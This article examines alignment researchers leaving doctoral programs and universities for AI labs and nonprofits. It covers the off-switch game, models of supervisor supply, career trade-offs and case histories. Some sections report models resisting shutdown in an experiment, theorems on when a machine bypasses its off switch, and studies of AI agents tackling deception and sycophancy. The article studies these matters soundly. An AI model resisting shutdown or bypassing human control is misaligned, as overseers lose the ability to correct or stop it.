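# Alignment researchers who leave doctoral programs and universities for nonprofits and AI companies

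## What universities do for alignment theory, and how departures could weaken it

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Researchers in the field have been leaving doctoral programs and professorships since the mid-2010s, and faster since 2020, for nonprofit institutes and the companies that build the most capable AI models. In most sciences, universities train the theorists and check their ideas. If enough alignment researchers leave, the field may lose part of its usual source of new theorists and tested ideas.

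Definitions of "alignment" vary. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, reports that alignment is commonly defined as the process of ensuring that an AI's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intended. Scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values present systems have, if any, and much of the current research therefore uses a narrower definition that covers only behaviour. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole.

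Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual part of alignment research, as opposed to experiments on existing models. One branch, agent foundations, studies idealised reasoning and decision-making.

### An example: when would a machine let someone switch it off?

Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it will achieve less of that goal once it is off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues posed this as the shutdown problem and asked how to adjust an agent's utility function (the numerical score it maximises) so that the agent would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. Their best attempt was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

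*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed the set-up by giving the robot the objective of benefiting a human without telling it exactly what the human values. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

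A rational human allows the action only when U is not negative. Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on U = +10 and a 40% chance on U = −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human blocks the bad case. The paper's first theorem shows that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

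The theorem requires the robot to be uncertain and the human to be competent. If the robot is certain that U = 2 and the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 1.8 and acting is worth 2, so the robot does better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

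Other researchers then relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed any pattern of robot belief and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. It showed that even a perfectly helpful machine serving a perfectly rational human sometimes does best to bypass the switch. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant can see whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. The best average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code, but 1.75 if it runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code.

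In the most recent contribution, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the existing arguments and theorems need substantial further assumptions before they support fears of existential catastrophe. He also argues that the proposed technical solutions considerably reduce performance, and he leaves open whether the loss is worth accepting. In an experiment he reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next step would shut them down. Three models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in the three models it tested by explaining more clearly how to comply. Such experiments give answers quickly, whereas the theoretical question has taken more than a decade, and each advance came from someone finding the weak assumption in earlier work.

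Much of that work came out of universities, but it had ties to nonprofits and companies from the start. The 2016 paper came from the University of California, Berkeley, and one of its four authors also listed OpenAI as an affiliation. The 2017 paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, named after the nonprofit MIRI.

### The employers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the organisations that have drawn people away from universities. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. It was long the organisation most closely associated with agent foundations, and in January 2021 it still described its work as foundational mathematical research. In 2024 it announced that it would prioritise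 policy, communications and technical governance over technical alignment research. By December 2025 it listed two teams, communications and governance (MIRI, 2025).

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, as Aaronson recounts in his 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*. ARC says it now studies formal mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave. When it advertised for "alignment theory researchers" in 2022, it wanted methods that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning. Redwood Research is another nonprofit that employs alignment researchers.

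OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. All three employ alignment researchers.

### What a doctoral program provides

The university channel is how universities train and supervise alignment theorists, review their ideas and publish the results. Most people enter it through a doctorate, which involves several years of original research under a professor.

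An essay by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, which mainly gives Adam Gleave's own view, describes how a PhD can help train a "research lead", someone who can generate new research directions, judge which are worth pursuing and eventually supervise others. They estimate that becoming one takes about five years. The scarcest part of the training is a mentor's judgement. Testing an idea alone may take six months, whereas an experienced supervisor can often see within a week that it won't work, so a supervised student learns from many more ideas. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week.

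Mentorship is especially important for theory. Working without a mentor may do little harm in a field where experiments give quick feedback, but Gleave and colleagues expect it to do much more harm where they do not. A theorist can build on a mistaken definition for a year before anything goes wrong. Supervisors and peer reviewers (outside researchers who assess a paper before publication) catch some of the mistakes that experiments would reveal in other fields.

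A doctoral program also gives students more or less guaranteed funding for three to five years, which is enough time to try two or more risky lines of work. Students with a hands-off supervisor can choose almost any topic. According to Gleave, managers at companies often set research agendas from the top down, while nonprofits such as Redwood and ARC often have a fixed agenda and a staff too junior to mentor well. Under pressure to publish, doctoral students learn to write for researchers who do not already share their concerns and to defend their work to them.

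One reader of the essay objected that many doctoral programs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave accepted much of the criticism but said even a mediocre program teaches habits, such as running an experiment several times and reporting the uncertainty, that he often finds missing in the work of people without such training. He also conceded that selective admissions might explain part of the difference. He relied on his own experience and did not compare similar people with and without doctorates, so his evidence supports his description of what a program offers better than any estimate of how much it helps.

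He acknowledges that a doctorate does little to teach a student whether a result matters for safety unless other people in the department care about alignment. A single interested professor can therefore make a large difference to what a student learns.

Finally, universities award doctorates. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, call the degree a prerequisite for a tenure-track post, which can become permanent. Professors in such posts supervise most doctoral students, so a person without a doctorate can do excellent research but has little prospect of training the next group of theorists inside a university.

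### Four ways to leave

When a student leaves a doctoral program without the degree, the university loses the research the student would have done there, and the student lacks the usual qualification for a professorship.

If a student instead graduates and takes no academic post, the training is complete and the thesis is public, so the university loses only a possible future supervisor.

A student or professor may go on leave and later return. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced in 2022 that he would spend a year working on alignment theory at OpenAI. He did not teach his quantum information course that year, but he kept 30% of his time for his research center, students and postdocs, and he planned to return to full-time teaching. Such leave interrupts supervision without ending it. It can also bring new people into alignment theory,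 as it did with Aaronson, who had until then worked mainly on quantum computing.

A professor may also resign. Current students then need another supervisor, and the university has a post to fill.

How much alignment theory loses when someone leaves always depends on what would have happened if they had stayed. It loses nothing when a student who would have changed subject anyway joins a company, but it loses a good deal if that student would have founded a research group. Nobody can tell which is the case when the student leaves.

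### What "thinning" could mean

The university channel can thin in four ways, and they need not happen together.

Departures may leave universities with fewer students, postdoctoral researchers and professors working on alignment theory. They may also leave fewer supervisors, which matters more for the future than for this year's output. A field can have many students and still depend on a handful of professors, which would make it more fragile than its total number of people suggests.

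Departures may also reduce the number of public papers, because someone who moves to a company may do more research but publish less of it. Aaronson had signed a non-disclosure agreement and told his readers he would not share proprietary information, although he promised to keep blogging his general thoughts about AI safety. Nonprofits have less commercial reason for secrecy, but their researchers may post work online without peer review, so it is checked less thoroughly.

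Lastly, researchers may pursue fewer topics. If people from ten departments join three organisations that set their own agendas, the range of questions can narrow even if the number of theorists stays the same. The topics also come to depend on the employer's strategy. A theorist who left a university to work on agent foundations at MIRI joined an institute that has since turned to other work, whereas a professor with a permanent post could have continued with the subject.

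### A small model of supervisors

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, treated professors as a population with a birth rate, because professors graduate doctoral students and some of those students become professors. Alignment supervisors can be described with a simple model of the same kind. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate the size of the real field.

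Let g be the number of students each supervisor graduates per year, f the share of those graduates who become supervisors in the field, and d the share of existing supervisors who leave each year. The number of supervisors then grows by a fraction gf − d each year, so S supervisors now become S(1 + gf − d)ⁿ after n years.

With 20 supervisors and g = 1, 20 students graduate in the first year. If f = 0.10, two of them become supervisors, and if d = 0.05, one existing supervisor leaves, so the total rises to 21. The table shows this case and three less favourable ones over ten years.

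| Graduates who become supervisors (f) | Supervisors who leave each year (d) | Yearly change | Supervisors after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | +5% | about 33 |
| 10% | 8% | +2% | about 24 |
| 4% | 5% | −1% | about 18 |
| 4% | 8% | −4% | about 13 |

More departures among professors slow the field's growth but don't stop it. When fewer graduates stay, the field shrinks even though professors leave at the same rate as before. Losing a graduate who would have become a supervisor reduces the total by one, just as a supervisor's resignation does, but more are lost through graduates. In the first year, the fall in graduates who stay (f) reduces the number of supervisors by 1.2, and the rise in professors' departures (d) reduces it by 0.6. The loss of graduates is also harder to notice, because no post becomes vacant when a graduate never applies.

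The comparison depends on g. Roy and colleagues found that American engineering professors graduate about 8.1 doctoral students each over a 20-year career, or roughly 0.4 a year. At that rate, a one-point fall in f does 0.4 times as much damage as a one-point rise in d. The field also needs to keep more of its graduates to avoid shrinking. With d = 0.05, the break-even share is 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5%. Roy and colleagues estimate that 12.4% of engineering graduates get a tenure-track post, and their figures for computer science in recent years are close to that. This agreement is not an independent check on the model, because their estimate also assumes a constant number of posts and a 20-year career.

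A more serious weakness is that the model treats f and d as independent, although universities hire largely to fill vacancies. In *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018) built a simulation in which each year's hiring equals the number of vacated posts plus any new ones. They found that professors' later retirement, after mandatory retirement ended in the 1990s, reduced hiring by about 20%. On this view, a professor who leaves makes room for a younger one. And if there are about eight graduates for every post, several can join companies before any post goes unfilled.

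Both points count heavily against the idea that departures shrink a whole discipline such as computer science, but less against the idea that they shrink a small specialism. A department that loses its alignment theorist can fill the vacancy with a computer scientist or mathematician from any other area. If it hires someone in databases, the department stays the same size, but alignment theory has one fewer supervisor.

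## The arguments for leaving a university and for staying

For several years people in AI safety have argued, mostly on online forums, over whether someone who wants to work on alignment should do a PhD. Most of them discuss where an individual will learn fastest, find the best tools and do the most useful work in the time available. They rely largely on their own careers, so the debate is better evidence of why people leave than of whether they should.

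Gleave and colleagues recommend a doctorate as the default for anyone who wants to become a research lead, though not for most people who want to contribute to AI safety. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues against doing one. Its author, who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, warns that the advice may not apply elsewhere.

### Training and teams

Gleave thinks a doctorate is usually the best way to learn to choose research questions. The student can learn from a supervisor, other professors, postdoctoral researchers and older students, and can practise predicting how each would judge a proposal and why. Eventually the student starts to disagree with the supervisor, which Gleave takes as a sign that the training is working. He advises people who mainly want to carry out experiments to join a strong engineering team instead, because they will learn faster there than in a PhD.

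*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a former student, replies that people learn best from quick feedback, and that doctoral students get little of it. A project lasts months or years, the supervisor may offer one meeting a week, and a supervisor with many students may not know the topic well. Managers at companies and nonprofits check in more often, and new staff can learn from a team. But the post also says a great mentor matters more than any of this, and it lists "research taste", the ability to come up with ideas and judge them, as a good reason to do a PhD. The two posts therefore disagree mostly about how often students find a good mentor, and neither has data on that.

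For a theorist, the extra meetings at a company help only if someone in them can spot a mistaken definition.

One reader of Gleave's essay doubted that training was the real issue. The reader said that almost everyone they knew who didn't want a PhD had personal reasons, such as avoiding depression, or expected powerful AI to arrive too soon. Gleave accepts that many doctoral students have mental health problems and get little support, but he thinks much of the strain comes with any open-ended research. His impression is that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may fare just as badly.

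In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Chughtai (2024) also counts a doctoral student's freedom as an advantage and adds that the funding is steadier than the short grants independent researchers rely on. But the freedom varies, because some professors hire students for a particular grant-funded project, and a supervisor who dislikes an idea can usually stop a student from pursuing it.

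### Degrees, jobs and pay

In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, Chughtai writes that machine learning employers care more about good work than about degrees, and that many people have succeeded in the field without a doctorate. But he notes that universities require professors to have one, and that government agencies and other large organisations that cannot easily judge technical ability themselves tend to look for one. One of his readers adds that studying in the United States is among the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work there.

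Leaving a doctoral program early does little harm to a career at a company, so a student can sensibly leave even though universities lose someone who might have supervised future students.

Many applicants have limited choice because jobs in AI safety are hard to get and good doctoral programs in machine learning have become very competitive. Both Chughtai and the former student recommend a doctorate as an option for people who cannot find a job in the field.

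Pay makes the move hard to reverse. Gleave observes that starting a PhD feels like getting richer after an undergraduate degree but means a massive pay cut after a company job. He advises people who take a company job first to keep to a strict budget. An article from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago introduces research on how large the gap between academic and company pay is. The weight alignment researchers give to money is harder to establish. In *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026), a recruiter says that people in AI change jobs partly for money and partly out of "some ego about changing the world", but the recruiter was describing the industry's staff in general.

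*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, advises universities against trying to match outside offers. It argues that science works best as a broad system in which researchers can thrive at every level, and that pay within universities has already become more unequal.

### Computing power and unreleased models

In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, Chughtai (2025) names several kinds of research that benefit from a frontier lab's models and computers. Staff can test whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, build deliberately flawed models to test safety techniques on, and look for ways to supervise systems more capable than people. It also seems to him that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs more and more computing power.

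Working at a company also helps researchers choose problems and get their solutions adopted. The former student complains in *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* that academics often invent a problem, convince themselves it is important and spend years on it, while a company's staff hear about safety problems at once and can put a solution into use. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Rowan Zellers also worries about the audience for his work, because academics turned to studying how to use large models as building them became more expensive, and the window for his own research seemed to be closing. Transformer reports in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that companies and better-funded nonprofits now do an increasing share of safety research.

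How much a student loses by staying depends on the subject. A participant in the discussion under *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* calls access to computing power a "medium-sized deal". Academics can test an idea on a small model, but they then have to interest someone with a larger budget in trying it at scale. Theorists lose less by staying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, proved their theorems about the off switch without a large computer. The former student also concedes that nobody expects fundamental research to go straight into a product.

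That exemption for theory is weaker now that the models can do research themselves. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, report that the median researcher at OpenAI gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour, using models months ahead of public ones. A theorist at a university may well want such a model to help with the research, even without needing to study it.

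### Independence and freedom to publish

Chandar and Frazier nevertheless decided against working at a lab. Friends and colleagues at their universities, Stanford and the University of Texas, had left for what the two call the "Silicon Tower". They fear that as labs draw away professors and students, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They are writing about public oversight of AI in general, but their concern also applies to alignment, because someone outside the companies has to be able to check a company's claim that its model is safe.

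Other researchers can check a result only if it is published. Technology companies once attracted academics partly by letting them continue to publish, but have published less as competition has grown, according to Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025). Academics are constrained too, because they need grants, committees favor fashionable topics, and the pressure to publish rewards work that reviewers will accept. But a professor does not need an AI company's permission to publish a result that embarrasses the company.

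People who join an AI company often hope to influence it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying from the inside to stop Google's AI deal with the Pentagon, which Google signed anyway. That was a single dispute over military use, and it does not show that safety staff lack influence over how a company trains its models.

Some writers object to lab jobs altogether. *Several promising software engineers have asked me: Should I work at a frontier AI lab?* always answers "No", arguing that the labs' main product is research that makes AI more capable and that none of them is on track to solve the hard alignment problems. One reader responded by asking how anyone would align the leading systems if the companies building them had no alignment researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a similar appeal to lab employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave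 frontier AI companies* (2026). He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but says their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, so his letter supports leaving companies more than it supports staying at a university.

### Should timelines decide?

A person's timelines are their estimate of when AI will be able to do most human intellectual work. Gleave thinks becoming a research lead looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, because the training takes about that long. If it is ten years away, someone who starts training now would still have about five years to contribute as a research lead.

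A reader objected that AI of this kind, if expected "within ten years", could arrive next year, so someone who expects it may need to start research at once. Another reader replied that research does not have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD makes someone's work three times as good, getting one may still be the better choice, even if it halves the time they can spend on that work.

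In early 2023 a careers adviser used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to estimate when delaying a career for a PhD is worthwhile. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence was July 2027, but forecasters gave a 41% chance that it was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. If work done after its arrival is useless, a six-year delay preserves 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a little more than twice as effective. The adviser concluded that a person's fit with a particular PhD usually matters more than timelines, especially because doctoral students already do research.

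Another participant agreed that personal fit mattered but thought the conclusion too general. Most forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive had moved closer over the preceding years, the participant argued, so fewer people should do PhDs than before, and those who did should be a better fit. The adviser doubted that deciding in advance how many people should take each path was a good way to allocate talent. Some writers now allow for very short timelines. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not.

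The two sides disagree about how long human alignment research will remain useful, and a calculation with illustrative numbers shows why it matters. In this example, a student who leaves now produces 1 unit of useful research a year, while a student who stays produces 0.5 a year during a five-year PhD and 2 a year after it. If the research remains useful for 4 more years, leaving produces 4 units and staying produces 2. If it remains useful for 15, leaving produces 15 and staying produces 22.5.

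In the 4-year case, leaving yields 4 units and staying yields 0.5 × 4 = 2. In the 15-year case, leaving yields 15 units and staying yields 0.5 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 22.5. If p is the probability of the 4-year case, leaving is better on average when

4p + 15(1 − p) > 2p + 22.5(1 − p).

This simplifies to 2p > 7.5(1 − p), so p must exceed 7.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.79. A student who considers the two cases equally likely should stay, because staying averages 12.25 units and leaving averages 9.5. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

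| Assumption | Advantage of leaving in the 4-year case | Advantage of staying in the long case | Leaving wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 7.5 | 0.79 |
| Graduate produces 3 a year | 2 | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| Graduate produces 1.5 a year | 2 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| Student produces 0.8 a year during the PhD | 0.8 | 9 | 0.92 |
| Long case lasts 10 years | 2 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| Person who leaves reaches 1.5 a year after five years | 2 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
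| Student learns after two years which case holds, and leaves if it is the short one | 1 | 7.5 | 0.88 |

With the original numbers, the student who stays catches up after seven and a half years. This result depends most on the assumption that people who leave never improve. If they reach 1.75 units a year after five years, staying has no advantage even in the 15-year case. The case for staying then depends on whether a doctorate improves a researcher much more than five years at a company would, and nobody in the debate has measured that.

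The last row comes from Chughtai, who points out that starting a PhD does not commit anyone to finishing it. A student can leave if a better opportunity appears or AI advances faster than expected, which makes starting less risky. He warns that leaving may upset the supervisor and harm the wider safety community. For instance, a professor who has lost one alignment student may hesitate to take another. The option to leave is also worth less to people who would not use it. The former student thinks many unhappy doctoral students stay because quitting feels like failure, and recommends setting a date in advance to reconsider, as they did.

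If a unit of research is worth twice as much in the 4-year case, perhaps because the work is more urgent, the threshold falls from 0.79 to 0.65.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Most of this debate took place before AI systems could do much research on their own. Companies' models now prove major theorems. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, after helping to solve long-open problems. If a theorist can hand proofs to a machine, the best available machine becomes more valuable, and spending years learning to write proofs may be less worthwhile.

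AI systems have also begun to do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. A score of 1 would mean the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The agents scored 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 according to Anthropic, and outperformed human researchers.

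In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten known alignment problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human method, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the people closed 20%.

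A second test produced a more awkward result for advocates of long training. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so guidance from experienced researchers had no measurable benefit.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with humans was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. Every problem also came with a ready-made test of success, so the agents did not have to decide what to measure, which is much of what a doctoral student is supposed to learn.

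Models have become good at the next stage, designing experiments once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight open-ended problems in AI research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the experts with less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The advantage in computing time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15-fold to 4.4-fold.

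AI models do much worse at judging which problems and plans are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only pairs with a clear gap between the scores. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, a model's score could be off by ten percentage points either way.

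Before discussion, the human researchers' preferences in that study agreed only 53% of the time, by the same kind of estimate. After discussion, even strongly held preferences agreed only 68% of the time. If experienced people agree so little about which proposals are good, it is hard to tell how much of their judgement a longer apprenticeship would pass on.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In AI research, Owen (2026) gives an early "No" to the question in his title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

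In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why alignment may be especially hard to automate. They distinguish crisp tasks such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks such as deciding what the theorem implies for a real system, on which reasonable experts may disagree. In the off-switch game, a machine can check that the conclusion follows from assuming a rational human and an uncertain robot, but someone must still judge whether those assumptions describe any robot that could pose a risk.

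Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written alignment research to be harder to catch than human ones. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. This is a reason to have more people who can judge alignment research, and to keep some of them independent of the company whose model produced it. It does not prove that a PhD teaches the skill, since Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on the hardest of these tasks.

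In the earlier calculation, the same evidence can favour either leaving or staying. Suppose better models raise the output of everyone at a lab by half. If only the person who leaves now benefits, they produce 1.5 units a year, and leaving does at least as well as staying in both cases. If the graduate joins a lab after the PhD and gets the same boost, they produce 3 a year, and the threshold falls only from 0.79 to 0.71. But if machines take over the proofs and experiments, and good judgement becomes the scarce skill, a graduate trained in it might produce 3 a year while someone without it still produces 1. The threshold is then 0.90. The labs' models are also only months ahead of public ones, so a student who waits for the public versions loses less than one who never gets them.

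### Effects on other people

All these calculations count only what one person produces. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that if an applicant turned down a job at a safety organisation, it would usually go to someone else in the field. A doctoral place might go to someone with no interest in AI safety. If the employer's second choice is 80% as productive, the person who leaves adds only 0.2 units a year to the field, or 0.8 over four years. Staying adds 2 units over the same period, so it is the better choice even when time is short. The advantage disappears if the doctoral place would also have gone to an alignment researcher, as it might in a group that specialises in the subject.

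The calculation also omits the research that graduates make possible if they become professors and supervise students. Chughtai thinks more people should consider becoming professors and setting up AI safety groups at prestigious universities. Suppose that, in the 15-year case, a graduate who becomes a professor enables students to do 10 extra units of research. If the graduate is certain to become a professor, the threshold rises from 0.79 to 0.90. If the chance is 12.4%, as Roy and colleagues estimated for engineering graduates, the threshold rises only to 0.81.

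Adding to the supply of supervisors is therefore a weak reason for a typical student to stay, but a much stronger one for a student with a good chance of becoming a professor. AI labs are likely to want to hire many of the students who could become professors.

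## Case histories: doctoral students and new graduates

Daniel Ziegler started a machine learning PhD at Stanford and went on leave two weeks later. Catherine Olsson left a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University after three years, with a master's degree. Both found jobs at OpenAI. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is a long interview with the pair, published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. The interview helped make their route a recommended one.

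### How two departures became advice

Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT and done research there in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software works. He had almost no experience with machine learning. At Stanford he realized that he would have to learn a lot before he could do useful research, and that he had no ideas of his own for making AI safer that he thought would matter much. In the same weeks he had a medical scare, which proved to be a false alarm.

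Ziegler took a few months off, helped with a project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and applied to OpenAI and MIRI. To prepare for OpenAI's interview, he and a housemate worked through a list of about fifty papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Over about six weeks they read one or two papers a day and tried to reproduce a handful of the results. Both organisations offered him a job, and he chose OpenAI.

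There Ziegler became a research engineer on the safety team, which was training AI systems from people's judgements. In one of the team's experiments, people watched two clips of a simulated leg and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The system learned what they wanted from a few hundred such choices, so nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. The team's researchers proposed ideas of this kind, and Ziegler built and tested them. He said he had decided for himself which team had the most promising approach, but had not needed to invent one.

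Olsson liked her subject and her lab at NYU, and for a long time she could not say why she was unhappy. She later attributed it to solitary work, slow feedback and not having anything in particular she wanted her research to change. She would have left after two years, but NYU was stricter than Stanford about leave, so she spent a third year trying to make the PhD work. She expected to end up in a dull data science job. Instead she wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT, and he was hiring software engineers. Prestige and pay were part of what attracted her, and she became more concerned about AI's long-term effects after she arrived. By the time of the interview she was at Google Brain, studying small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. She later moved to Anthropic.

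The episode's subtitle referred to "fast paths into aligning AI". Olsson wrote a step-by-step guide to accompany the episode, and Wiblin pointed listeners to a grant fund that might cover their living costs while they retrained. He also compared Ziegler's six weeks of reading with the four to seven years a PhD might have taken.

That comparison leaves out most of Ziegler's training. He already had an MIT degree and a research record good enough for Stanford. The six weeks also prepared him for an engineering job, whereas a PhD is supposed to teach people to choose their own questions. Ziegler still thought he had taken the more effective path, because he expected it would have taken him a while to find a worthwhile question at Stanford.

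Olsson meant the fast path for engineers, and did not suggest that six weeks of reading would make anyone an alignment theorist. Some problems, such as defending image classifiers, had settled methods in 2018, and engineers could contribute to them immediately. Others were wide open and needed a different kind of thinking. She described MIRI's work on decision theory as a completely different type of work from deep reinforcement learning. She advised people who did want a doctorate to do something less structured than an undergraduate degree first, and to arrive with a project in mind.

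### Two students at Berkeley

Collin Burns was a doctoral student at Berkeley, working with Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, before he joined OpenAI. The papers listed on his site include two well-known tests of language models from 2021, one of general knowledge and one of mathematics. His main alignment paper as a student, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked inside a model for signs of whether it represents a statement as true. Instead of human labels, the method relied on consistency, since a statement and its opposite cannot both be true.

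The paper was experimental, but Burns also wrote a post for alignment researchers, *How 'Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision' Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, which he called "mainly conceptual rather than empirical". He worried that much alignment theory was hard to check and rested on doubtful assumptions, and that experiments on current models might reveal little about future ones. He wanted experiments that resembled the future problem as closely as possible.

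He took that aim to OpenAI. Burns and Izmailov (2024), in *Weak to Strong Generalization*, presented the problem of supervising a strong model with a weaker one, which Wen and colleagues later gave to AI agents. No AI systems more capable than people existed to test, so a weak model took the place of the human supervisor. The score measures how much of the gap between the weak model and a correctly taught strong one this training closes:

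(strong model taught by weak model − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

In one comparison, GPT-2, the weak model, was right about 62% of the time, and GPT-4 trained on correct answers was right about 90%. If GPT-4 reached 84% after learning from GPT-2, it would have recovered 22 of the 28 points, or 79% of the gap. A strong model that copied the weak model perfectly would recover nothing, so the team changed the training to give more weight to the strong model's own predictions. On some language tasks, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 30% to almost 80%. The change did not help with predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a skill companies rely on when they train chatbots from human feedback.

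Burns would have found this experiment, his best-known alignment work, hard to do at Berkeley because it used OpenAI's own GPT-4 family of models. Although he had left the university, the results still reached other researchers, and a leading machine learning conference accepted the paper in 2024.

Burns's public accounts explain his research better than his decision to leave. Burns (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, told an audience that OpenAI had formed his team because systems smarter than humans might arrive relatively soon. That was the company's reason for forming the team, and it may or may not have been his reason for leaving. OpenAI's biography of him mentions no completed doctorate. Pavel Izmailov, who presented the work with him, had defended a thesis at NYU in 2023, and both men had the same job title.

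Burns soon left OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) named him among the safety researchers who had gone by that August. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (2026), he later worked at Anthropic, and the US Commerce Department picked him to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then chose someone else while he was still being onboarded.

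Lawrence Chan's case is closer to alignment theory. In *Lawrence Chan*, a profile for the training program MATS, he names his Berkeley supervisors as Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 off-switch paper. He began in autumn 2018, expecting to contribute technical thinking and theorem proving. He first worked on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do, and hoped it would let a machine learn human values as a whole.

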